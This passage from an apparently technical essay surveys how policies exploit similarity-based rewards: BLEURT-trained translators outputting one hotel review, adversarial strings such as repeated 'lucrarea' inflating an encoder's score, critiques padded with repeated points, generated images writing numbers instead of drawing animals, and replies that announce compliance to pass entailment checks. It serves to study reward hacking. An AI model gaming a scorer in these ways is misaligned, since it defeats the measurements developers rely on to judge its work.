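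Joining several guesses also raised the score, from 0.62 to 0.64 with four guesses from one model. *LLM_Prompt_Recovery* (payanotty, 2024) offers a plausible but speculative explanation. The encoder averages the vectors of all the tokens, so joining guesses roughly averages their embeddings, which cancels what is specific to each guess and keeps what they share. In the simplified model, joining four unrelated guesses raises the cosine with any other text from 0.80 to 0.87. A policy could exploit this by listing several answers instead of giving one.

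The nonsense string "Text this PieceICWLISHTION aslucrarea" did even better, with a higher average score than any natural prompt. To find it, Yüksel built a string of up to ten tokens from left to right, trying the whole vocabulary at each position and keeping the token with the best average score against a pool of prompts, then made a second pass. Yüksel combined these findings with a fine-tuned model and finished 11th out of more than 2,000.

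*Prompt Recovery Challenge* used mutation and selection to evolve a single string, submitted it for every item regardless of the text, and finished 13th out of 2,175 teams. The search used only common whole words, so the attack didn't depend on unusual tokens. The score was only about half a percentage point lower on the private leaderboard, which suggests that the string exploited the encoder and didn't merely fit the public items.

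The winner added a string that repeated the Romanian word "lucrarea" many times to genuine guesses, which raised the score by up to 0.05. This gain was large, since the silver-medal team described in *Silver Medal in Kaggle Competition* finished 0.059 behind the top team. As payanotty explains, adding the encoder's end-of-text marker raises similarity, but the contest's version of the encoder didn't recognise the marker, so the winner searched exhaustively for ordinary characters with a similar embedding. Chen and colleagues later identified both the marker and "lucrarea" as sticky tokens in this encoder.

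A policy in training probably wouldn't discover "lucrarea", because it would first have to write the word by chance. But language models often write vague, all-purpose sentences, so training could easily reinforce those.

### Training translation models on one metric

The clearest evidence from training comes from Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*. They first trained translation models on reference translations in the usual way. They then tuned each model on one quality metric at a time, using minimum risk training, which minimises

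$$\mathcal{R}(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{\hat y} P(\hat y \mid x;\theta)\,\Delta(\hat y, y)$$

Here x is the source sentence, y is the reference translation, ŷ is a candidate translation and Δ is a loss that falls as the metric rises. The model generated 12 candidates for each sentence, and the update made the high-scoring ones more likely, much as GRPO does.

Of the six metrics, BLEU and BERTScore match pieces of the output with pieces of the reference. BARTScore uses the probability that a language model would generate one text from another. BLEURT, COMET and UniTE are models trained on human ratings to predict translation quality. They therefore resemble PrefBERT, the scorer that did best in Li and colleagues' comparison of rewards for open-ended replies.

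The table gives the results for English to German at the point where the optimised metric peaked. A fall of more than 100% means the score became negative.

| Metric optimised | Change in that metric | Change in BLEU | Change in BERTScore | Steps to peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | 100 |
| COMET | +13.4% | −14.8% | −3.0% | 550 |
| UniTE (reference only) | +19.1% | −31.7% | −11.5% | 400 |
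| BLEURT | +15.0% | −100% | −107.5% | 5,750 |
| BARTScore | +92.2% | −100% | −176.8% | 1,950 |

BLEURT and COMET scores rose by similar amounts, but training on BLEURT ruined the model's translations. Its most common output was a German hotel review praising the location and the staff, which it produced for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences. A second version, which differed by one capital letter, appeared another 386 times, so more than a third of the test set got essentially the same review. BLEURT scored the review 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.90 when it was "a". Yan and colleagues call this a universal translation, because it scores well against any reference.

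Training on BARTScore also produced universal translations. From German to English, the most common outputs were long repetitions of "Mallorca!"

BLEURT failed in only some translation directions. In translation into English from German, Chinese or Finnish, the BLEURT score rose by less than 2% and BLEU fell by 1% to 7%. BLEU fell by 97% in translation from English to Chinese and by 51% from English to Finnish.

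The researchers blame the training data for the hotel review. The English–German corpus contains many similar reviews, so the translation model could produce them easily, and BLEURT's own training data drew on translation corpora too. This explains why the exploit was a hotel review, but it doesn't fully explain the collapse. BLEURT held up on German to English with the same corpus, and the collapse into Chinese happened with a different one. For BARTScore, the researchers blame the method, since a score based on generation probability favours text that is easy to generate. When they tried a version that measured how well the output predicted the reference, they found universal *suffixes*, which a model could add to a correct translation without lowering its score.

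They tested two repairs on the English-to-German BLEURT run. The first mixed the metric's loss with the ordinary loss on reference translations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MRT}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$$

With λ at 0.4 or 0.6, BLEU and BERTScore stayed stable while the metrics trained on human ratings improved. The second repair combined BLEURT with either BERTScore or COMET, and both combinations eliminated the repeated outputs. The entropy of the outputs, a measure of their variety, rose from 6.58 with BLEURT alone to 11.55, the same as for the reference translations. This is the maximum for 3,003 sentences, reached when no two are alike.

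Combining BLEURT and COMET in the reward raised COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5% each. This is weaker evidence of better translation than it appears, because COMET was part of the reward and UniTE uses the same underlying language model. Yan and colleagues found that metrics that share an underlying model tend to rise and fall together, and they acknowledge that their method can't detect a flaw that all the metrics share.

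The semantic collisions suggest why combining scorers can help. Up to 77% of collisions also fooled a second model built on the same pretrained model, but none made for a BERT model fooled one built on RoBERTa. Different pretrained models can't be the whole explanation, though, since BERTScore and BLEURT both build on BERT-type models and still worked well together.

### Rewarding similarity to human critiques

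Comparing the points that two texts make, instead of their embeddings, doesn't prevent this kind of exploitation. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to critique two replies and choose the better one. A correct choice earned a reward of 1, plus a bonus if the critique was similar enough to a human-written one. To measure similarity, a language model listed the main points in both critiques and matched them.

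The first version of the reward used recall, the share of the person's points that the critique covered. The policy learned to make too many points, which raised its reward while its benchmark results got worse. A preliminary test had not revealed this problem. It used 49 critiques that the researchers had labelled by hand, written by a model that had not been rewarded for padding them, and recall was at least as accurate as F1 in every comparison.

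F1 also depends on precision, the share of the policy's points that match the person's, so irrelevant points lower the score. In longer training runs, the policy learned to offset this penalty by repeating identical points. Suppose the person made two points and the policy makes four, one of which matches. Precision is 0.25, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.33, below the 0.5 needed for the bonus. If the policy repeats the matching point five more times and the scorer counts every copy, precision rises to 0.67 and F1 to 0.57, so the critique gets the bonus with no new content.

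During these runs the bonus rose while the reward for correct choices fell. Wang and colleagues responded by telling the scoring model to check for repeated arguments first. The reward was still worth having. Across seven test sets, their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 63.4%, compared with 61.6% without the similarity bonus. (The paper gives 64.8% for the first figure, but the seven individual results don't average to that.)

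### Which scores collapsed and which held

The time a metric took to peak is a much better guide to whether training has gone wrong than the size of its gain. Yan and colleagues ran 42 combinations of metric and language direction, counting UniTE's two versions separately. In the eight where the metric took more than 1,000 steps to peak, BLEU fell by at least half. In the other 34, the metric peaked within 800 steps and BLEU fell by at most 39%. Large gains did not always come with large falls in BLEU. From Chinese to English, both versions of UniTE rose by 27%, but BLEU fell by no more than 12%.

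The long rise in BLEURT scores was probably as much a result of the translation model exploiting the metric as a cause of it. Scores kept rising because the model had found an output that BLEURT overrated, and each training step made that output more common. COMET scores stopped rising early because the model found no similar output. COMET may still have a universal translation that this training method, starting from these models, didn't find.

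BERTScore is better protected because it matches individual tokens, and a hotel review has few close matches in a sentence about something else. But it also resisted exploitation partly because training barely raised the score, by no more than 0.9% in any translation direction. The score also failed to rise when Zhao and colleagues trained on it. COMET and UniTE resisted exploitation without token matching, so token matching isn't essential. Access to the source sentence isn't essential either, because one version of UniTE was given only the output and the reference.

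A score that doesn't collapse under optimisation can still be a poor reward. Huang and Baldwin (2023), in *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, made small edits to translations and compared how far each metric and the human ratings fell. When they changed "a large pot" to "a large casserole", COMET fell by 2.44 standard deviations and the human rating by 0.95. BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET penalised the edits significantly more than people did in 25 of 36 comparisons. Training on such a metric would push a policy toward the exact wording of the reference. This is a milder fault than writing hotel reviews, but it doesn't improve the translation.

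A bare principle should be easier to exploit than any of these references. The translation metrics compared each output with a different reference, so an exploit could dominate the outputs only if it scored well against all of them. CLIP is open to the same kind of exploit, in the form of images that match many captions. A principle stays the same for every prompt, so an exploit has to score well against only one text. Song and colleagues needed a new search for every input, but with a fixed principle one successful search would be enough for the whole training run. This is an inference from how the score is calculated, since none of these experiments trained on a bare principle.

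## Scoring images, captions and behaviour with CLIP

With CLIP, a developer can use embedding similarity to score anything that can be turned into a picture. The score is still the cosine similarity between two embeddings, but one comes from an image and the other from a sentence, so the developer needs no reference image. A sentence such as "a humanoid robot kneeling" can be the whole specification. Experiments with CLIP are therefore closer to training on a written principle than the translation experiments were, although most of their sentences describe what a picture contains rather than a quality it should have.

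OpenAI trained an image encoder f and a text encoder h together on about 400 million captioned images. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs and minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log\frac{\exp\left(\cos(f(x_i),h(c_i))/\tau\right)}{\sum_{j}\exp\left(\cos(f(x_i),h(c_j))/\tau\right)}$$

plus a matching term that picks the right image for each caption. Here x is an image, c is a caption and τ is a scaling constant. The loss falls when an image is closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. A match doesn't need a cosine near 1, and nothing limits the score of an image unlike any in the training data.

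### Steering an image generator

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each of many steps. At step t, it predicts a mean μ and a variance Σ for the slightly cleaner image that comes next. CLIP guidance shifts the mean in the direction that raises the similarity between image and caption:

$$\hat\mu(x_t|c) = \mu(x_t|c) + s\,\Sigma(x_t|c)\,\nabla_{x_t}\left(f(x_t)\cdot h(c)\right)$$

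The gradient gives the direction in which to change the pixels to raise the similarity fastest, and the guidance scale s sets the size of that change. As in best-of-n selection, the generator's weights stay the same, but the score now influences every step of generating each image.

Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, compared this method with classifier-free guidance, which uses no scorer. The generator predicts the noise ε twice, once with the caption and once with an empty caption ∅, and exaggerates the difference:

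$$\hat\epsilon(x_t|c) = \epsilon(x_t|\varnothing) + s\left(\epsilon(x_t|c) - \epsilon(x_t|\varnothing)\right)$$

CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score, a measure of how well an image matches its caption, much more than classifier-free guidance did. The researchers suspected that it was finding adversarial examples, images that CLIP overrates. After using human ratings to choose the best guidance scale for each method, they showed people pairs of images and asked which one matched the caption better or which looked more photorealistic, collecting 1,000 comparisons for each question.

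| Guidance | Photorealism (Elo) | Caption match (Elo) |
|---|---|---|
| None | −88.6 | −106.2 |
| CLIP | −73.2 | 29.3 |
| Classifier-free | 82.7 | 110.9 |

Under the standard Elo formula, people would prefer the classifier-free image to the CLIP-guided one about 71% of the time for photorealism and 62% of the time for caption match. They would still prefer CLIP-guided images to unguided ones on caption match about 69% of the time, so the higher CLIP score reflected a real improvement but greatly overstated it.

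Nichol and colleagues steered the images with a CLIP model they had trained on noisy images, and measured the final score with a smaller public CLIP model. The second model also gave the images inflated scores, perhaps because the two models shared much of their training data. A second CLIP model is therefore a poor reference evaluation.

Using CLIP only to select images seems safer than following its gradient, which can push an image away from anything the generator would normally produce. Selection can return only images that the generator would have drawn anyway. When people compared images from GLIDE and an older generator, DALL-E, they judged that GLIDE's matched the caption better in 83% of cases. This fell to 71% when CLIP chose the DALL-E image, while GLIDE's advantage in photorealism barely changed, from 91% to 89%.

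Classifier-free guidance soon replaced CLIP guidance. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) wrote that recent text-to-image models relied critically on classifier-free guidance.

### Texture without shape

Jain, Mildenhall and colleagues (2021), in *Zero-Shot Text-Guided Object Generation with Dream Fields*, used CLIP to build 3D objects from captions. They represented each object as a neural radiance field, a small network that gives the density and colour of every point in a volume. A renderer turns the field into an image from any camera position p, and training adjusts the network's weights θ to minimise

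$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} = -f(I(\theta,p))\cdot h(c)$$

over random camera positions. A radiance field normally learns from many photographs of one scene, which together determine its shape. Here the similarity score was the only constraint.

Without further constraints, partly transparent blobs floated near the camera and material filled the whole view. The textures suited the caption, but the geometry was unrealistic. CLIP evidently scores the right surface patterns highly, whether or not they belong to a solid object.

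Several of the repairs closed one shortcut but left another open. When the cameras covered only a narrow arc, training tended to produce flat objects like billboards, so Jain and colleagues placed cameras all the way around. They also added a reward for transparency, up to a target of 88%, to clear away the floating material. Against a plain white or black background, training met the target by spreading material thinly through the scene. With random backgrounds but no transparency reward, opaque material filled the scene and hid the background. Using random backgrounds and the transparency reward together worked.

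Random backgrounds are a form of augmentation, changing an image at random before scoring it so that an exploit has to work despite all the changes. Lee and Chang (2022), in *Understanding Pure CLIP Guidance for Voxel Grid NeRF Models*, tested three kinds separately. Without augmentation, the results were noisy and incoherent. Colour changes, shifts and cut-outs produced suitable textures, but on points scattered through space. Random backgrounds pulled the material together into something like a single object, and combining these two kinds gave objects that matched the prompt more clearly. Random changes of perspective removed stray background texture from an apple tree but made a plate of food look almost like a cartoon.

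Augmentation also made the score harder to optimise. Scenes stayed empty unless Lee and Chang added a separate term that encouraged material to form inside a central sphere. They suspect augmentation left the optimiser with no useful gradient at the start.

Two smaller CLIP models, ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, produced coherent objects, while the larger ViT-L/14 produced very noisy ones. Lee and Chang suggest that adversarial images become easier to find as models grow. On several prompts, combining ViT-L/14 with either smaller model gave finer detail than one model alone, though it made a pizza less detailed.

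They also measured how often CLIP picked the right prompt for a finished object from a set of 153. All the methods below used ViT-B/16 during optimisation. The explicit grid stores density and colour directly at each point, while the neural grid computes them with small networks.

| Method | Correct, judged by ViT-B/16 | Correct, judged by ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Dream Fields | 93.5% | 59.8% |
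| Explicit grid | 90.9% | 83.0% |
| Neural grid | 98.7% | 88.2% |

The CLIP model used in optimisation ranks Dream Fields above the explicit grid, but the other model ranks the explicit grid well above Dream Fields. Lee and Chang's own inspection supports the second ranking, since they found many of the Dream Fields objects unrecognisable. The original Dream Fields results looked much better, which they attribute largely to LiT, a different image-text model. A second CLIP model can therefore expose exploits specific to the first, but the GLIDE result suggests that it will miss exploits that work on both.

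### Written words in place of objects

An image can contain writing, though it can't copy a sentence as a text reply can. Black and colleagues found a policy using writing to exploit its reward when they trained the image generator Stable Diffusion with reinforcement learning. Their method treats each denoising step as an action and rewards the finished image. Instead of CLIP, they used LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, to describe each image, and BERTScore to measure how much of the prompt the description covered.

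The reward worked fairly well for prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike". The untrained generator never succeeded on that prompt, but it improved by learning from easier ones. Nearly all the images also became more like cartoons, which the researchers had not intended. They suggest this may be because pictures of animals doing human activities are usually cartoons, or because LLaVA may recognise cartoons more easily.

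When prompts asked for a number of animals, the policy learned to exploit the reward by writing the number in the image instead of drawing that many animals, the visual equivalent of the announcing reply. One picture had eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas".

Researchers had already fooled CLIP by adding text to images, so replacing LLaVA with CLIP would probably not have helped. A generator that could spell would presumably learn this exploit sooner. A developer can withhold the reward from images that contain writing, but only if the principle doesn't require writing.

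Black and colleagues had no general remedy for over-optimisation, so they looked through the saved versions of each policy and used the last one from before the images deteriorated. Even with ImageReward, a reward model trained on human choices, one of four prompts showed signs of over-optimisation within 25,000 reward queries.

### One image for ten paintings

Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, looked for a single image that would match many captions at once. For a set of captions C, they minimised

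$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\min_{c \in C}\cos\left(f(x),h(c)\right)$$

so that each improvement had to raise the caption with the lowest score. For their first test, they used the titles and artists of ten famous paintings. The real paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 against their own titles. An unrecognisable image that the search had built from random pixels scored 0.54 or 0.55 against all ten.

They tried three ways of searching. The first started from a random image and followed the gradient. The second also used the gradient but limited how far each pixel could move from an existing picture, so the result looked like that picture with some odd patterns on it. The third used only the scores, as reinforcement learning does, and evolved images over 18,000 rounds of about 31 candidates, or roughly 560,000 scores in total. Training on a reward can probe it a comparable amount, since one pass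 over the medical prompts used by Gunjal and colleagues takes about 320,000 scores.

In a second test, the researchers made new images to match 25 categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then measured what share of the real photographs in those categories scored lower than the fooling image.

| Search | Score against the ten titles | Photographs beaten | Same image after repair | New image after repair |
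|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient from random pixels | 0.54–0.55 | 99.9% | 3.2% | 63.2% |
| Limited changes to a picture | 0.45–0.49 | 99.8% | 1.9% | 44.6% |
| Scores only | 0.32–0.38 | 97.9% | 1.3% | 38.6% |

The images also outscored 74% to 89% of the photographs in the other 975 categories, which the search had not targeted. Rewording a principle during training may therefore do little to stop an exploit, because an image that matches one wording will probably match others with a similar meaning.

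Freiberger and colleagues trace the weakness to the modality gap. CLIP places image embeddings in one region of the space and text embeddings in another, so even a well-matched pair has a cosine of only about 0.3. The simplified model of text embeddings, in which all texts share a common direction, extends to this case. Suppose that captions share a direction u, images share a different direction w at right angles to it, and each embedding also has a specific part d:

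$$e_{\text{caption}} = \sqrt{m}\,u + \sqrt{1-m}\,d_c, \qquad e_{\text{image}} = \sqrt{m}\,w + \sqrt{1-m}\,d_x$$

If the specific parts are at right angles to both shared directions, the cosine between a real image and its caption is (1 − m) times the cosine between their specific parts. With m = 0.3 and a cosine of 0.43 between the specific parts, the pair scores 0.30. An artificial image whose embedding is u would score √0.3, or about 0.55, against every caption. I chose these numbers to resemble the measured scores, but the mechanism doesn't depend on them.

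The repair in the table moves the two regions closer together. Freiberger and colleagues shifted every image embedding by −0.25Δ and every text embedding by +0.25Δ, where Δ is the difference between the average image embedding and the average text embedding. This largely preserved CLIP's accuracy, and the old fooling images almost entirely stopped working. But new fooling images, found by searching again with the repair in place, still beat 39% to 63% of the photographs. Training resembles this second test because the policy keeps searching against whatever scorer the developer uses.

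The same caution applies to their other defence, a classifier that recognised altered pictures with 99% accuracy. It was trained on images made by one kind of search, which was not designed to evade it. The attack also worked on the newer image-text models BLIP and SigLIP.

### Captions written for CLIP

CLIP can also score text against an image. In *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward*, Cho, Yoon and colleagues (2022) wanted captions with more detail than the human-written references in the MS COCO dataset, which tend to mention only the most obvious objects. Their reward was 2.5 times the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the image and caption, with negative values set to zero. Each update compared the rewards for a caption found by a wider search and the model's default caption, and made the first more likely if it scored higher.

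The captions became more detailed but ungrammatical. One description of an airport ended "outside a terminal window motion position area motionn". The researchers think this happened because CLIP never learned to model language. It was trained to tell captions apart, and captions that list relevant words are easy to tell apart.

They responded by training the text encoder on grammar. They damaged reference captions by repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words, and trained a small network on top of the encoder to estimate the probability that a caption was undamaged. They also kept training the encoder during this stage, on both the grammar task and the original CLIP task. The new reward was twice the CLIP reward plus the network's probability estimate.

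The table compares the rewards on four measures. CIDEr measures overlap with the reference captions. Retrieval is the share of captions for which a CLIP model ranks the right image first. Background recall is the share of words about the background in separate human annotations that the captions also include.

| Reward | CIDEr | CLIP score | Retrieval | Background recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 124.9 | 0.759 | 20.9% | 13.1% |
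| CLIP | 11.2 | 0.860 | 42.5% | 20.8% |
| CIDEr and CLIP | 124.6 | 0.772 | 24.4% | 13.0% |
| CLIP and grammar | 71.0 | 0.793 | 35.8% | 21.8% |

Human-written captions scored only 29.5% on retrieval, far below the ungrammatical captions. A developer who used retrieval as the reference evaluation would have chosen the worst-written captions. The background scores show that the added detail was real, and the grammar reward preserved it. Adding CIDEr to the CLIP reward also protected the grammar but lost almost all the extra detail.

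People preferred the captions from the grammar-corrected reward to those from the CIDEr reward by 51% to 31%, with the rest tied. They also preferred them to captions from a model trained only to imitate the references, but by a smaller margin of 49% to 42%, and the two sets described relations between objects about equally well. Cho and colleagues describe a strong preference, which seems too generous for the second comparison given that the test used 50 images.

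Sarto, Moratelli and colleagues (2024), in *Positive-Augmented Contrastive Learning for Vision-and-Language Evaluation and Training*, also report that the plain CLIP reward leads to overly long and repetitive captions. They blame the noisy web captions in CLIP's training data. To build their scorer, PAC-S++, they adjust both of CLIP's encoders using the cleaner captions in MS COCO, and add synthetic images and captions as extra examples of good matches. They report that using PAC-S++ as a reward produces richer captions with fewer repetitions and grammatical errors than the CLIP reward does.

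The two explanations could both be true, and neither repair isolates a cause. PAC-S++ also agrees slightly better than CLIP with human ratings of existing captions, with a rank correlation of 54.5 compared with 51.2 on one set of expert ratings. Ratings of ordinary captions are little help in judging how a scorer handles captions like the airport one, which few people would write. Cho and colleagues' approach is easier to adapt to a new failure, because a developer who sees a policy producing bad outputs can create more examples like them and train the scorer to reject them.

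### Rewarding an agent from a sentence

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated humanoid on tasks that were each specified only by a sentence, such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The policy moved the humanoid's joints, a simulated camera captured the result, and the reward was the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the image and the sentence.

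The humanoid succeeded in every attempt at five of the eight poses: kneeling, standing up, raising its arms, doing the splits and sitting in the lotus position. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of attempts and never crossed its arms or stood on one leg. The researchers suspect that CLIP couldn't distinguish the two arm poses from ordinary standing, and that the humanoid's round feet may make balancing on one leg impossible. One of the researchers judged 100 attempts per pose, counting an attempt as successful if the humanoid held the pose for at least half the time.

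These results depended on how the simulation looked. With the original graphics, the success rate for kneeling was 36%. More realistic textures raised it to 91%, and a better camera angle raised it to 100%. The size of the CLIP model mattered even more. The humanoid's success rate was 100% when trained with the largest of four models and zero with the other three. Agreement between the CLIP reward and human labels improved smoothly with size, so it did not predict the size at which training would start to work.

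This seems to contradict Lee and Chang, who got worse results from a larger CLIP model. The results probably differ because of how much freedom the optimiser had. A radiance field can produce almost any image, including ones that exploit the scorer's errors. Images of the humanoid can only show it in physically possible poses, so the optimiser can find few adversarial images and a more accurate scorer helps. A language model can write any sequence of words, which makes it more like the radiance field.

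Rocamonde and colleagues also proposed a way to remove irrelevant information from the score. The developer writes a second sentence describing the normal state, such as "a humanoid robot". With v, g and b as the unit-length embeddings of the image, the goal sentence and the baseline sentence, and L as the line through b and g, the reward is

$$R = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert \alpha\,\operatorname{proj}_L v + (1-\alpha)\,v - g\right\rVert^2$$

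The effect is easier to see after splitting v into its projection p onto the line and a remainder q at right angles to it:

$$R = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert p-g\rVert^2 + (1-\alpha)^2\lVert q\rVert^2\right)$$

When α is 0, this is the ordinary cosine. As α rises, differences unrelated to the change from baseline to goal count for less, and at α = 1 they don't count at all. An image that is wrong in every other way would then receive no penalty for it, so a high α could make exploitation easier. Most intermediate values worked better than either extreme. The adjustment brought the kneeling reward closer to human labels, particularly for smaller CLIP models, but the five successes above didn't need it.

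The method did much worse on tasks that required handling objects. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FuRL*, tested it on ten simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a door or pressing a button. They also tried adding a similarity reward to a task reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. Most of their runs used LIV, an image-text model designed for robotics.

| Reward | Average success over ten tasks |
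|---|---|
| Similarity only | 0% |
| Task success only | 37% |
| Task success and LIV similarity | 28% |
| Task success and CLIP similarity | 38% |
| Task success and corrected LIV similarity (FuRL) | 76% |
| Task success and corrected CLIP similarity (FuRL) | 70% |

Rewarding similarity alone solved none of the tasks, and adding it to the task reward either hurt performance or made almost no difference. In the door task, the gripper moved to where it would be after opening the door, without touching the handle. In the window task, it moved close to the window and stopped. The resulting images looked roughly right, but a single image shows little about whether the robot has done the task. Kneeling is an easier goal because reaching the pose completes the task.

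FuRL corrects the similarity score by adding two small trainable networks to the frozen encoders. Once the robot has succeeded at least once, the networks learn from a ranking loss,

$$\ell = \max\left(0,\; r(o^-) - r(o^+) + \delta\right)$$

which is zero only when an image from a successful attempt, o⁺, outscores one from a failed attempt, o⁻, by at least δ. A similar loss ranks later images in a successful attempt above earlier ones. To reach that first success, FuRL alternates control between the main policy and a second one that learns from the task reward alone. This alternation accounts for much of the improvement, since it raised the average to 54% with the LIV score uncorrected.

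The correction relies on a reliable success signal from a simulator. Most written principles have no such signal, so a developer would need people or a more trusted judge to label outputs during training. Fu and colleagues expect larger models to reduce the misalignment but not eliminate it.

### Whether CLIP can score "not"

Many principles concern what an output should leave out, and CLIP handles these badly. Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, note that search engines built on CLIP return yellow coats for the query "not a yellow coat". They argue that more training data can't fully solve this, because the problem lies in the geometry of CLIP's embedding space.

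Their argument sets out conditions that an ideal space should meet. An image of x should be less similar to the text "not x" than to any other text. Two negated texts should also be more similar to each other than the original texts are, because "not a dog" and "not a cat" are both true of most things. Placing every negation directly opposite its original would meet the first condition easily, but it fails the second:

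$$(-t_x)\cdot(-t_y) = t_x\cdot t_y$$

The negated texts are then exactly as similar to each other as the originals are. Kang and colleagues prove that no other arrangement works either if the space must also represent the basic content of images.

The proof is less of a problem for a reward with a fixed principle, which needs only one text embedding to be in the right place. The stricter conditions matter when one space has to handle every possible sentence. If some direction in the space separates images with people from images without them, cosine similarity with the opposite direction can score the absence of people. For a single principle, the weak point is the text encoder, which usually fails to map "no people" to that opposite direction.

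Other evidence also suggests that the information is partly present but the usual score doesn't use it. Cao's reweighting experiment points that way, though it didn't use CLIP models. Kang and colleagues compare CLIP's separate embeddings for each word with those for each image patch, then pass the resulting grid of cosines to a small trained network. This improved results on several benchmarks, but the network may have learned some of its handling of negation from its own training examples. Benchmarks of fixed images also can't show how reliable the method would be as a reward.

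A simpler option is to score images against "people" and subtract that score from the reward. This avoids relying on the text encoder to handle "no", but it creates a new exploit, since random noise doesn't resemble people either. The developer would also have to reward what the image *should* contain.

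## Scoring text by entailment

An entailment reward can require that a source text imply the output, or that the output imply a sentence saying it meets the principle. The first requirement encourages a policy to say less, and a policy can satisfy the second by adding that sentence to its output.

### Three labels and two directions

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether a premise implies a hypothesis. Its training sets usually have three labels. For the premise "The trials of vitamin D disagreed about colds," the hypothesis "There was more than one trial" is labeled *entailment*, because it must be true if the premise is. "All the trials agreed" is labeled *contradiction*, and "The trials were expensive" is labeled *neutral*, because the premise doesn't determine whether it is true.

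A trained model assigns probabilities to entailment, neutral and contradiction, which add up to 1. If the reward is the probability of entailment, neutral text scores low, as contradictory text does. A reward that only penalises contradiction doesn't penalise neutral text, so an output can score well by making no claim that the other text could contradict.

To reward faithfulness, the developer uses the source as the premise and the output as the hypothesis. To reward a principle, the developer instead uses the output as the premise and writes a hypothesis for it to imply. In the vitamin D example, the hypothesis could be about the reply or the evidence. The table gives the labels a literal reader would choose.

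| Reply | "The reply says when the evidence is uncertain." | "The evidence on vitamin D and colds is uncertain." |
|---|---|---|
| Complying | Neutral or entailment | Entailment |
| Opposite | Neutral or contradiction | Contradiction |
| Repeating | Neutral | Neutral |
| Announcing | Entailment | Neutral |

The repeating reply, which embedding similarity ranked first, fails under both hypotheses. But under the first hypothesis, only the announcing reply is sure to pass, because it contains the hypothesis almost word for word. The complying reply never mentions a reply, so a model that reads literally may label it neutral. Entailment takes the premise as true, so the announcing reply passes even if its claim of candour is false.

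The announcing reply fails under the second hypothesis, but the policy can pass by changing only the announcement: "The evidence on vitamin D and colds is uncertain. Vitamin D tablets prevent colds, so take one every day." In logic, adding statements to a premise never cancels what it already implies, so the reply still passes despite the bad advice. A real entailment model might give it a lower score, but the definition of the task doesn't require that.

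The second hypothesis also omits the condition introduced by "when". Under the principle, a response should express doubt only where the evidence is uncertain, so a developer who used the same template for every question would reward false doubt about settled ones. Someone has to sort the prompts first by whether the evidence is uncertain, which requires much of the judgement that the model was supposed to learn from the principle.

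The training experiments described here check outputs against sources, references or retrieved evidence. What they imply for principles is an inference.

### A summariser trained on entailment

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) ran the fullest test, in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*. They used XSum, a set of about 200,000 BBC news articles in which the opening sentence serves as the reference summary of the rest. These sentences often contain details that appear nowhere else in the article, so a model that imitates them learns to make details up. Earlier research had found that the rest of the article implied only 20% of the opening sentences.

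Roit and colleagues first trained T5 language models on the references in the usual way, then continued with reinforcement learning. The scorer was an entailment model with 11 billion parameters, which took the article as the premise and the summary as the hypothesis. Over a whole summary, the reward adds up to

$$r(x,y) = (1-\alpha)\,\log P(\text{entailment} \mid x,y) + \alpha\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}$$

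where x is the article, y is the summary, π is the policy and π₀ is the supervised model it started from. The second term is a KL penalty, and α sets its weight.

Because the reward is a logarithm, the exact solution multiplies the starting model's probability for each summary by the entailment probability raised to the power (1 − α)/α, which is 9 when α is 0.1 and 4 when α is 0.2. If an extra detail cuts the entailment probability from 0.95 to 0.80, the odds of leaving it out rise by a factor of 4.7 at α = 0.1 and 2.0 at α = 0.2. Real training stops short of this solution, but both settings push the model toward leaving out such details.

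The table shows results for the largest policy, which also had 11 billion parameters. For the human judgements, three people rated each of 100 summaries and were told to answer "no" for any slight flaw.

| Measure | Supervised model | α = 0.2 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model accepts the summary | 63.9% | 83.2% | 94.7% |
| People find it fully supported by the article | 27.3% | 39.0% | 56.6% |
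| People find that it gives the important information | 61.6% | 70.6% | 78.0% |
| People find it concise | 35.0% | 45.3% | 61.0% |
| ROUGE-L (overlap with the reference) | 37.6 | 37.3 | 34.8 |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 20.1 | 17.7 |
| Share of tokens that also occur in the article | 68.9% | 72.1% | 75.0% |

At α = 0.1, the reward doubled the number of summaries that people judged fully supported and raised the score on a separate automatic check based on question answering from 41.1 to 54.8. Filtering the supervised training data with the same entailment model helped much less, and people accepted 31.3% of the resulting summaries. The policy trained with the reward took more of its words from the article, but the average copied passage stayed at about one word, so it wasn't earning the reward by copying sentences.

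The score understated how many errors remained, though. The entailment model accepted 95% of the final summaries, while people accepted 57%. This 38-point gap had been 37 points before training, so the policy doesn't seem to have learned to exploit the scorer's errors, but training didn't remove them either. By majority vote, people rejected 39 of the 100 summaries from the α = 0.1 policy. In 28 of these, the fault was a small addition, typically a name, number, place or job title that wasn't in the article. The entailment model had accepted most of those 28. Roit and colleagues suspect that the model drew on facts it already knew, a weakness that language-model judges share.

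### Why saying less pays

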